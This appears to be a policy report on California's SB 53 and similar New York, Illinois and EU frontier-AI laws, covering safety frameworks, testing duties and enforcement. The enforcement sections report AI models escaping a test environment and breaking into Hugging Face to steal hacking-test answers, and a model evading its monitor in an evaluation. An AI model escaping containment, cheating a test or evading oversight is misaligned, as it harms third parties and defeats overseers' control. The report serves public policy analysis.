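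Several excuses companies gave in 2025 would not work under these rules. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, so Google could no longer delay a report by calling a public release a preview. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. The law also has no exemption for a new model that is weaker than the company's best, which is the reason OpenAI gave for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1. Such a model would need a report if its training exceeded 10^26 operations.

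The report can still contain little detail. The law requires only summaries, and only of assessments the developer made under its framework, so a worrying result from a test outside the framework may never appear. The developer may also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

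### Duties outside the launch

A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about its compliance with its framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely announced it had tested a model for weapons risk would now probably be breaking the law, but announcing nothing would not count as a false statement.

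SB 53's ban on misleading the public also covers promises that a company leaves out of the framework the law requires. If Anthropic departed from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, that alone wouldn't violate the statute, but misleading the public about whether it follows the policy could.

The law keeps most reporting on internal use confidential. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The word "any" suggests that a developer that made no such assessment would have nothing to send, although it must still describe in its framework how it manages the risk.

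Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident count only after someone has been hurt. Developers don't have to report the theft of a model's weights, for example, unless it has led to death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, so developers wouldn't have to report a result like Mythos 5.1 evading its monitor in Anthropic's evaluation.

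The whistleblower rules may matter most for testing. In their June 2025 report for the governor, Bommasani and colleagues noted that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and that many whistleblower protections cover only violations of law. SB 53 closes much of this gap by requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. An employee who reasonably believes that a developer skipped a promised test can now report a legal violation to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

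### Does the law require a test?

SB 53 comes closest to requiring a test where it requires developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous abilities. On the most lenient reading, a company could comply by stating that it sets no thresholds and assesses nothing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave some support to this reading in its September analysis, where it wrote that the bill prescribed no particular standards and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

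A stricter reading fits the statute's wording better. The statute defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document with no method of assessment is arguably not a framework. The provision on safeguards also relies on assessment results, and the act is to be interpreted liberally to serve its purposes. A large developer therefore probably has to assess its frontier models in some way, but the assessment need not be a test. A company could compare a new model's benchmark scores with an old one's, or ask its staff for their opinion, without ever trying to get the model to explain how to make a pathogen.

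SB 53 does not require any particular test, such as virology questions or red-teaming. It also does not require an outside tester, although Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists independent assessments among the things a framework must include. The developer must describe its approach to using third parties and report how far they took part in assessing each model, but it can lawfully report that they took no part.

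SB 53 does not require a model to pass its assessment before release. If an assessment shows that a model is dangerous, the developer has to publish a summary of that result and do whatever its framework prescribes. This constrains some companies, since most published frameworks contain conditions for halting a release. If a large developer includes such a condition in the framework it uses for SB 53, it is illegal for the developer to release a model in breach of that condition.

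### A developer that promises little

Suppose a company earned $2 billion last year and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a large frontier developer. Its framework covers all ten subjects in a few pages. It counts a model as dangerous only if the model could guide a beginner through every step of making a biological weapon. Two managers decide whether a model meets that definition in a one-day review of benchmark scores. The company uses outside testers "where appropriate", and the chief executive may release a model whatever the result of the review.

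If the company launches the model on 1 June, it must first hold the one-day review, because its framework promises one. By then it must also publish a report that summarizes the review and its result and discloses that no outsider took part. It must also file summaries of any internal-use assessments, report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and tell the truth about all of this.

The company does not have to run its own tests on the model. If the managers conclude that the model crosses the threshold, the company must disclose that conclusion but can still launch. The attorney general might argue that "where appropriate" does not describe an approach to using third parties, or that two managers reading benchmark scores does not count as a protocol. The text gives a court little guidance on how specific the company must be.

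Suppose the company skips the review to launch a week earlier, publishes its report on 7 June, or advertises "extensive" weapons testing that never happened. Each would violate SB 53, but in 2024 a company could have done any of them and faced only some bad press.

Even this company is easier to judge than one that publishes nothing, if someone reads the reports. But this does little to influence a company that doesn't care about its reputation.

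### Changing the framework

A large developer can also get out of a commitment by amending its framework. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need approval or have to give advance notice.

If the same company had promised a two-week virology test but ran out of time, it could delete the promise on 30 May, launch on 1 June and publish the new framework as late as 29 June. For up to four weeks after launch, the public would see only the old promise. The attorney general could sensibly argue that the published version binds the company until a new one replaces it, but the statute doesn't settle the point. The transparency report would still be due on 1 June, and a careful reader might notice that it described no virology test.

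Companies often change their frameworks without making the changes clear. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Companies gave some explanation for eight of the revisions. In those eight, they did not mention 30% of the material changes, counting additions. For another 34%, they mentioned the general kind of commitment without making clear what had happened to it.

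Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a threshold partly by whether a model could double the pace of AI progress seen in 2020–2024. When it later announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, it dropped the figure and the dates and referred only to "historical rates".

AI models did much of the coding for this study, and no second person coded the changes independently. The coders often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the combined 64%. The general finding is still relevant to SB 53, because a justification explains why a company changed its framework and need not list what it changed. Zhu found no improvement after the law took effect, but this is weak evidence because the comparison covers only three revisions before that date and five after it. Zhu also found that xAI published no account of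 its revision of June 2026, which contained 44 material changes. That many changes seem like enough to trigger the duty to justify them, but the threshold is uncertain because the statute doesn't define "material modification".

Zhu recommends requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would be enough. Readers would also benefit if companies had to keep old versions online, which SB 53 doesn't require. Anthropic's compliance framework lists changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can't check the list against them.

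### Which promises became duties?

The table lists the testing promises in the White House and Seoul pledges and shows the status of each for a large frontier developer under SB 53 as enacted. Every duty in the table covers only catastrophic risks.

| Promise | Status under SB 53 | What the law adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **White House, 2023** | | |
| Red-team each major release internally | Duty only if in the framework | – |
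| Use independent experts in red-teaming | Duty only if in the framework | The company must report how far outsiders took part in its assessments |
| Examine weapons, hacking, tool use and self-replication | Duty only if in the framework | The framework must address these dangers where they could be catastrophic |
| Examine bias and other harms to society | Voluntary | – |
| Disclose safety procedures | Duty | The company publishes its framework |
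| Publish safety evaluations | Duty | A summary is enough, and only of assessments under the framework |
| Publish the results of adversarial tests | Duty only if the framework includes such tests | A summary is enough |
| **Seoul, 2024** | | |
| Assess risks before release | Duty only if in the framework | A framework with no assessment at all is probably unlawful |
| Assess risks before and during training, as appropriate | Duty only if in the framework | – |
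| Consider outside evaluations, as appropriate | Duty only if in the framework | The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties |
| Set danger thresholds | Duty | The company chooses them |
| Explain how safeguards will limit the risk | Duty | The company chooses the safeguards |
| Withhold a model if its risk stays above the threshold | Duty only if in the framework | – |
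| Follow the framework | Duty | A breach can bring a civil penalty |
| Explain outsiders' part in assessing risks | Duty | – |
| Explain outsiders' part in checking compliance | Voluntary | – |
| Give governments details too sensitive to publish | Mostly voluntary | The state receives incident reports and summaries on internal use |

*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, described the bill as codifying the companies' voluntary commitments. This is true of the promises to publish and the Seoul promise to follow a framework. But the promises to red-team, bring in outsiders and hold back a dangerous model become duties only for companies that choose to write them down.

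The law could weaken one of the older promises. The White House pledge lasts only until regulations cover the same issues, so a company that signed it could argue that SB 53 has ended its promise to red-team every major release, even though SB 53 doesn't require red-teaming. The pledge's wording doesn't rule this argument out, but the argument isn't strong, because the pledge also covers subjects such as bias and the labelling of AI-generated images, and the White House probably had federal rules in mind.

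### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California came close to requiring much more in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047, also by Wiener. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, keep the results and make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have required developers to hire independent auditors and to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have created a state board to issue guidance.

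Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, in September 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system. But he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts to develop an evidence-based approach.

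SB 53 does not resolve the first of those objections. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test, so it focuses even more on the biggest companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained about this in 2025, citing DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. The working group had itself cautioned against using ordinary measures of company size. The two bills differ mainly in how much they require of the companies they cover.

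The working group published its final report on 17 June 2025 and took no position on any bill. Its motto was "trust but verify": the state should have companies disclose what they know, since they know their models best, and independent people should then be able to check it. Bommasani and colleagues called outside risk assessment essential and warned that transparency is often not enough without some way to verify what companies disclose. For tests before release, they wanted the public to know how much time and access outside evaluators had, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could disclose. They also supported legal protection for independent researchers, who can face bans or lawsuits under companies' terms of service for probing a model's flaws.

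The experts weren't opposed to detailed rules either. They noted that California's building code limits each stair to a height of 7.5 inches, yet builders still put up houses every day.

SB 53 follows the first half of the motto much more than the second. It requires disclosure, but developers need only summarize the extent of outsiders' involvement, and researchers got no protection. An earlier version of the bill provided for independent audits from 2030, which the committee acknowledged matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Legislators removed the audits in the last weeks before passage, among many changes made to meet opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the reports on internal use confidential. Contractors lost their place in the whistleblower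 protections, so outside red-teamers and auditors are not covered.

The Chamber of Commerce and its allies still opposed the bill after these cuts, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Anthropic supported the bill, contrasting its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It argued that without a law, developers could face growing pressure to scale back their safety programmes to compete. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

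CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, found that in other states too, the most demanding bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Such a law adds little work for the leading developers, who already do most of what it requires, and more for a company that publishes its reports late or not at all. But it ties the legal minimum to what the industry was willing to do when the bill passed.

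By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the legislature can adopt those changes, and requiring developers to run particular tests would take a new law.

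## Has SB 53 been enforced, and could its penalties stop a defector?

As of 5 December 2026, no company is publicly known to have paid a penalty or reached a settlement under SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in mid-November over cybersecurity incidents, but it isn't clear that the suit relies on SB 53. The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, and OpenAI says it complied. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with what a large developer could earn by launching early, so most of the law's deterrent effect has to come from other consequences of being caught.

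### The first accusation

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for hacking under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place all the safeguards the framework requires at that level. If so, OpenAI broke SB 53's requirement that it follow its own framework. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

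The missing safeguards were those against misalignment. They are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The framework requires them for "large-scale internal deployment", so the dispute was mainly about how OpenAI's own staff used the model. It did not concern the separate safeguards against misuse by customers.

### Two readings of one table

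OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a table that lists each danger threshold alongside its risk and required safeguards. For High hacking ability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, appears only in the risk column. The risk described there is that a model able to get round OpenAI's controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, prevent the company from tracking other dangers.

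OpenAI argued in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of the launch, that the safeguard exists to deal with that risk, so a model needs it only if it has both abilities. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in later versions.

This reading is reasonable because the table puts each safeguard beside the risk it addresses. A second table in the framework adds some support, since it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as the response to long-range autonomy. Read literally, that entry would require the report for every model rated High in any category. But the first table lists no misalignment safeguards for models rated High in biology, so OpenAI probably didn't mean the entry literally.

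The Midas Project's reading fits the framework's wording better. The safeguards column already contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI could easily have added autonomy as another. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, also said that High hacking ability would "probably" trigger these safeguards. The post was written before anyone was arguing about a particular model.

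The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make in a Safeguards Report. In the report, staff explain to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's leaders, why the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore have argued in a report that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't act alone for long. It is odd to use the same argument as a reason for not needing the safeguards at all. The practical difference may have been small, though, because OpenAI said the group had confirmed that the model lacked autonomy.

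Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks. The other evidence in the system card is mixed:

- CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.
- The model completed 80% of the attack scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor.
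- It solved none of the multi-stage attacks in one test by the outside evaluator Irregular, and in other tests it sometimes gave up and had to be told to continue.

OpenAI rated the model High for hacking because it couldn't rule that level out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent even though it had no test that could rule it out.

OpenAI did monitor its staff's use of the model, but it reviewed that activity after the fact and acknowledged in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks. If the safeguards were required, OpenAI probably didn't have them. The case therefore depends almost entirely on which reading is right. The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, but OpenAI's is plausible enough that a court might hesitate to fine the company.

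### Enforcing a company's own words

Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and the same approach here would favour the state. But courts are reluctant to punish anyone under a rule that gave no fair warning. It is unclear which principle would prevail when the company facing the penalty also wrote the rule. SB 53 excuses misleading statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no matching exception for breaking a framework. A sincere misreading would therefore be more likely to reduce OpenAI's fine than to defeat the case.

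OpenAI could have avoided the argument by amending its framework before the launch, which SB 53 lets a company do without anyone's approval. It had time to do so, since it said in December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could reach High for hacking, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). If a note on launch day is enough to settle what a promise means, a company can wait to explain the promise until it knows whether keeping it would be inconvenient.

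Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex is known.

The autonomy defence became harder to make for OpenAI's later models. In July 2026 the company disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a hacking test. The models reportedly worked on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). This doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same five months earlier, but Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, could now point to a model with clear long-range autonomy and ask what safeguards OpenAI had in place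 for it.

Several experts also thought the models had reached "Critical", the level at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed but thought this could be disputed. One way to reach Critical requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face met that description.

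### A vaguer document for legal purposes

By then, OpenAI had published another framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. It is the company's designated framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the European code. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
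| Dangers with defined levels | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Hacking, weapons including nuclear and radiological ones, loss of control |
| Response to High hacking ability | Specific requirements, including misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | "Appropriate" measures |
| Response to Critical hacking ability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
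| Outside evaluators | OpenAI will use them if it decides that deeper testing is warranted and they are available | OpenAI "may" consult them |
| A rival with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, on stated conditions | No such provision |

The new document covers more dangers and smaller disasters, but it is much less specific about what OpenAI must do. It sorts models into three tiers without listing the safeguards each tier requires. It also doesn't contain the promise that OpenAI allegedly broke with GPT-5.3-Codex, so a similar accusation would be hard to make under this framework. The missing provision on rivals may matter little, because a company that has promised only "appropriate" measures has less need of an exception.

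OpenAI's document may be general because it has to satisfy both California and the European Union, rather than because OpenAI fears enforcement. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework still guides its approach to the most serious risks. But a promise that appears only in that framework is now harder to enforce. The attorney general's best argument would probably be that OpenAI had misled the public about whether it was keeping the promise.

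### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project accused OpenAI a second time in September 2026, this time under the new framework. It said OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had instead published ratings under the Preparedness Framework. The company again said it was confident in its compliance.

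In the framework, OpenAI commits to using the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it doesn't explicitly promise to publish them. But it does promise to record the results of risk assessments in the transparency report, and SB 53 requires that report to summarize them.

For hacking, the omission may be mostly a formality, because the third tier is defined much like the Critical level, and OpenAI publicly rated Astra Critical. The omission matters more for loss of control, which has no category of its own in the Preparedness Framework. Readers of Astra's system card can't tell which loss-of-control tier OpenAI assigned, or whether it assigned one. The framework that describes these tiers states that OpenAI currently estimates the risk, so some result should exist. OpenAI can reply that the same framework calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", but this part of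 the accusation still looks stronger than the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

### How the other developers complied

The five leading American developers all had frameworks by mid-2026. It is less clear whether the eight Seoul signatories that lacked a full one in December 2025 have published one since. Many of them may fall outside SB 53, but outsiders often have to guess which companies it covers because companies rarely publish how much computation they used.

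Of the possible breaches in SB 53's first year, SpaceXAI's late model card for Grok 4.5 is the simplest. If the law covered that model and the company published no other report at launch, it missed a fixed deadline, and proving that would not require interpreting a framework. No enforcement action over it is publicly known.

### Who would notice a breach?

SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions, and in the first year it largely has. The Midas Project made the best-known accusations by comparing companies' published documents with their promises. This method can reveal a late report or a missing rating, but unless an employee speaks up, it can't reveal that staff cut a two-week test to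 two days.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Anyone else who notices a breach, whether the Midas Project or a victim such as Hugging Face, must persuade the attorney general to act.

The public can't use records requests to obtain the incident reports that companies send to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the office won't produce its first summary until 2027, according to CalMatters (2025). Nobody outside government can therefore say how many reports companies filed in 2026.

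About 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which detected and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, according to Mission Local and KQED. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, nevertheless told a state hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The law counts most incidents only after someone has been hurt. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

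*Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), treats gaps like these as implementation problems. It identifies three early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents. It also recommends that the state build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government hears about serious incidents.

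OpenAI's two frameworks show why the level of detail matters. If California accepts general language, companies have little reason to write anything a critic could hold them to. But the state can't simply demand more detail, because the statute gives companies wide discretion over what they promise.

Singer and colleagues are more positive than ARI about verification, and say California's approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. ARI's description fits the statute better, because SB 53 requires no audits and gives no agency a routine role in testing models. However, the state may be acquiring some of the necessary expertise, as Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

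### A launch brought forward by two weeks

A large developer can be fined for four things: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework. The fine depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large, which has just over $500 million in annual revenue.

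The figures in this example are invented. A developer expects a new model to add $2.5 million a day to its profits until a rival model overtakes it on a fixed date. In its framework, the developer has promised to spend two weeks before release testing whether the model could help someone build biological weapons. It instead releases the model two weeks early, runs the test afterwards, and falsely claims in its transparency report that it followed the framework. The early release adds 14 × $2.5 million, or $35 million, to its profits.

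To deter the developer, the expected fine plus its other losses must exceed that gain. The expected fine depends on how a court counts violations, because the statute doesn't define a counting method. The developer has arguably committed three violations by breaking its framework, publishing a non-compliant report and making a false statement. The attorney general might also argue that each violation counts separately for each of the 14 days, which would bring the total to 42. The table assumes a one-in-four chance that the developer is fined the maximum for every violation.

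| Violations counted | Maximum fine | Expected fine | Other losses needed to deter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1 million | $0.25 million | More than $34.75 million |
| 3 | $3 million | $0.75 million | More than $34.25 million |
| 42 | $42 million | $10.5 million | More than $24.5 million |

The fine alone would deter this developer only if there were a more than 83% chance that a court would count all 42 violations and impose the maximum for each. That is improbable because the statute mentions severity but not duration, and a court would probably not impose the maximum for a breach that hurt nobody.

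The fine also looks too small to keep other companies from following a defector, even though that takes a smaller penalty than stopping the defector. In the five-firm illustration, it took an expected penalty of just over 3% of what a release earns, or about $15 million for a release worth $500 million. At these odds, the expected fine is lower than that even with 42 violations.

These results depend on hypothetical profits, and the fine could deter a company whose model earned only $50,000 a day. But companies gain most from launching early when a model is valuable and a rival is close behind, so the fine is least likely to deter them in those cases.

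### Costs beyond the fine

A company can lose much more in other ways, as OpenAI found after the attack on Hugging Face. Iowa's attorney general (2026) sent the company a multistate letter in August, criticizing it for not confirming that its test environment was secure. Later that month, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Delaying such a run could easily cost more than $1 million. But these consequences followed a public incident, and a company that skips a test without causing one may face none of them.

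Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can force a company to hand over internal records, which might show whether it ran a promised test. An investigation is therefore a serious threat to a developer with something to hide, even if the eventual fine is small.

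The November suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The summary of the allegations in the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) names no statute. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) points to public nuisance, an older legal theory that covers conduct harming the community at large. California's biggest case about unsafe AI testing could produce the first ruling on what SB 53 requires, but only if the complaint also includes a claim under that law. Bonta's January 2026 action against xAI rested on law other than SB 53.

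Older laws can carry larger penalties than SB 53. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the court counted violations by the number of misleading communications. A developer that falsely advertised its safety testing to millions of customers might therefore face larger penalties under ordinary consumer law than under SB 53.

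California has additional power over OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, the California Attorney General's office obtained concessions, including one that OpenAI would prioritize safety, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions to California and Delaware. The one it considers most important requires directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. These terms bind only OpenAI, so they give the state no extra power over a rival that skips its tests.

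## What do New York, Illinois and the European Union add?

The European Union requires developers to test their most capable models, but New York and Illinois, like California, don't. The EU's AI Act has imposed this duty since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws that closely follow California's SB 53, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois adds a yearly outside audit starting in 2028.

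### New York before and after the amendment

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill at first also required outside evaluation, but CSIS reports that this requirement met fierce opposition and was dropped.

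Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments repealed and replaced the June text, so its ban on risky releases never took effect.

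The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. The main duties are also the same, since the developer must have and follow a safety framework and publish a transparency report by release. Like SB 53, it leaves the choice of tests, outside testers and conditions for release to the developer.

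New York's legislators explained in the act's findings that the major developers had already voluntarily made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information. New York therefore turned an existing norm into a legal minimum, much as California had.

New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's SB 53 requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" each one. New York's wording could make it easier to challenge a framework that promises outside testing only "where appropriate".

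New York is also setting up an office to administer the law within its Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Large developers will pay for the office, which can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could therefore ask for more information about tests without a new statute. It probably could not require the tests themselves, because the act allows rules only to implement its existing provisions.

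A large developer must also file a statement and pay its share of the office's costs before operating a frontier model in New York. This requirement is a little like a licence, but the act lists names, addresses, owners and contacts as the contents of the statement, and nothing about safety.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois' SB 315 is now Public Act 104-0538, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, and the first to make them hire an independent auditor.

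The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has two start dates. Whistleblower protection, incident reporting and a registration duty like New York's begin on 1 January 2027. The duty to publish a report with each new model seems to begin then too, since the Act gives no later date for it. The duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency reports. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to find out whether the developer ran the tests it promised. Unlike a watchdog that reads only public documents, the auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, so it could discover that staff had cut a test short.

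The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient. The act limits this by barring each from having a financial interest in the other and by banning fees that depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the requirements and the reasons for it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

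The audit may come too late to affect a particular release. If a company launches a model in February 2028 and its auditor reports in December, the public could have been using a badly tested model for ten months. A short, vague framework would also make the audit easier.

### The European duty to test

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights. The act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models.

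Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, which covers red-teaming. The article doesn't specify which tests to run or when, though the act's preamble refers to evaluating a model before it first goes on the market.

The detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote to help companies comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask companies that sign to complete a full assessment before they put a model on the European market:

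1. Identify the model's risks. The list must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.
2. Analyse each risk, partly by testing the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for behaviour that nobody expected.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a margin for error.
4. If they aren't, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

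Testers must try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would. The tests must also be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice among developers. This definition helps keep the standard from falling when companies cut back on testing, whereas a rule that only required them to match common practice would weaken once most of them tested less.

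Signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions. One applies when the new model is no riskier than a model that has already been through the process. The comparison model must be the company's own or one it has full information about, including the weights. That would normally rule out G42's method of comparing its model's scores with those of another company's model.

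A company is also excused if it looked for evaluators early and couldn't appoint any. It must then treat their absence as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether to release the model. This exception is reasonable because qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company could abuse it by making a half-hearted search.

By the release date, the company must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office may allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and has sent an interim report. The full report must justify the decision to release and include all relevant test results. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can judge some of the model's answers for themselves.

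Signatories have to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore know far more about a model than the public does.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and would meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopted it.

### Who signed the Code

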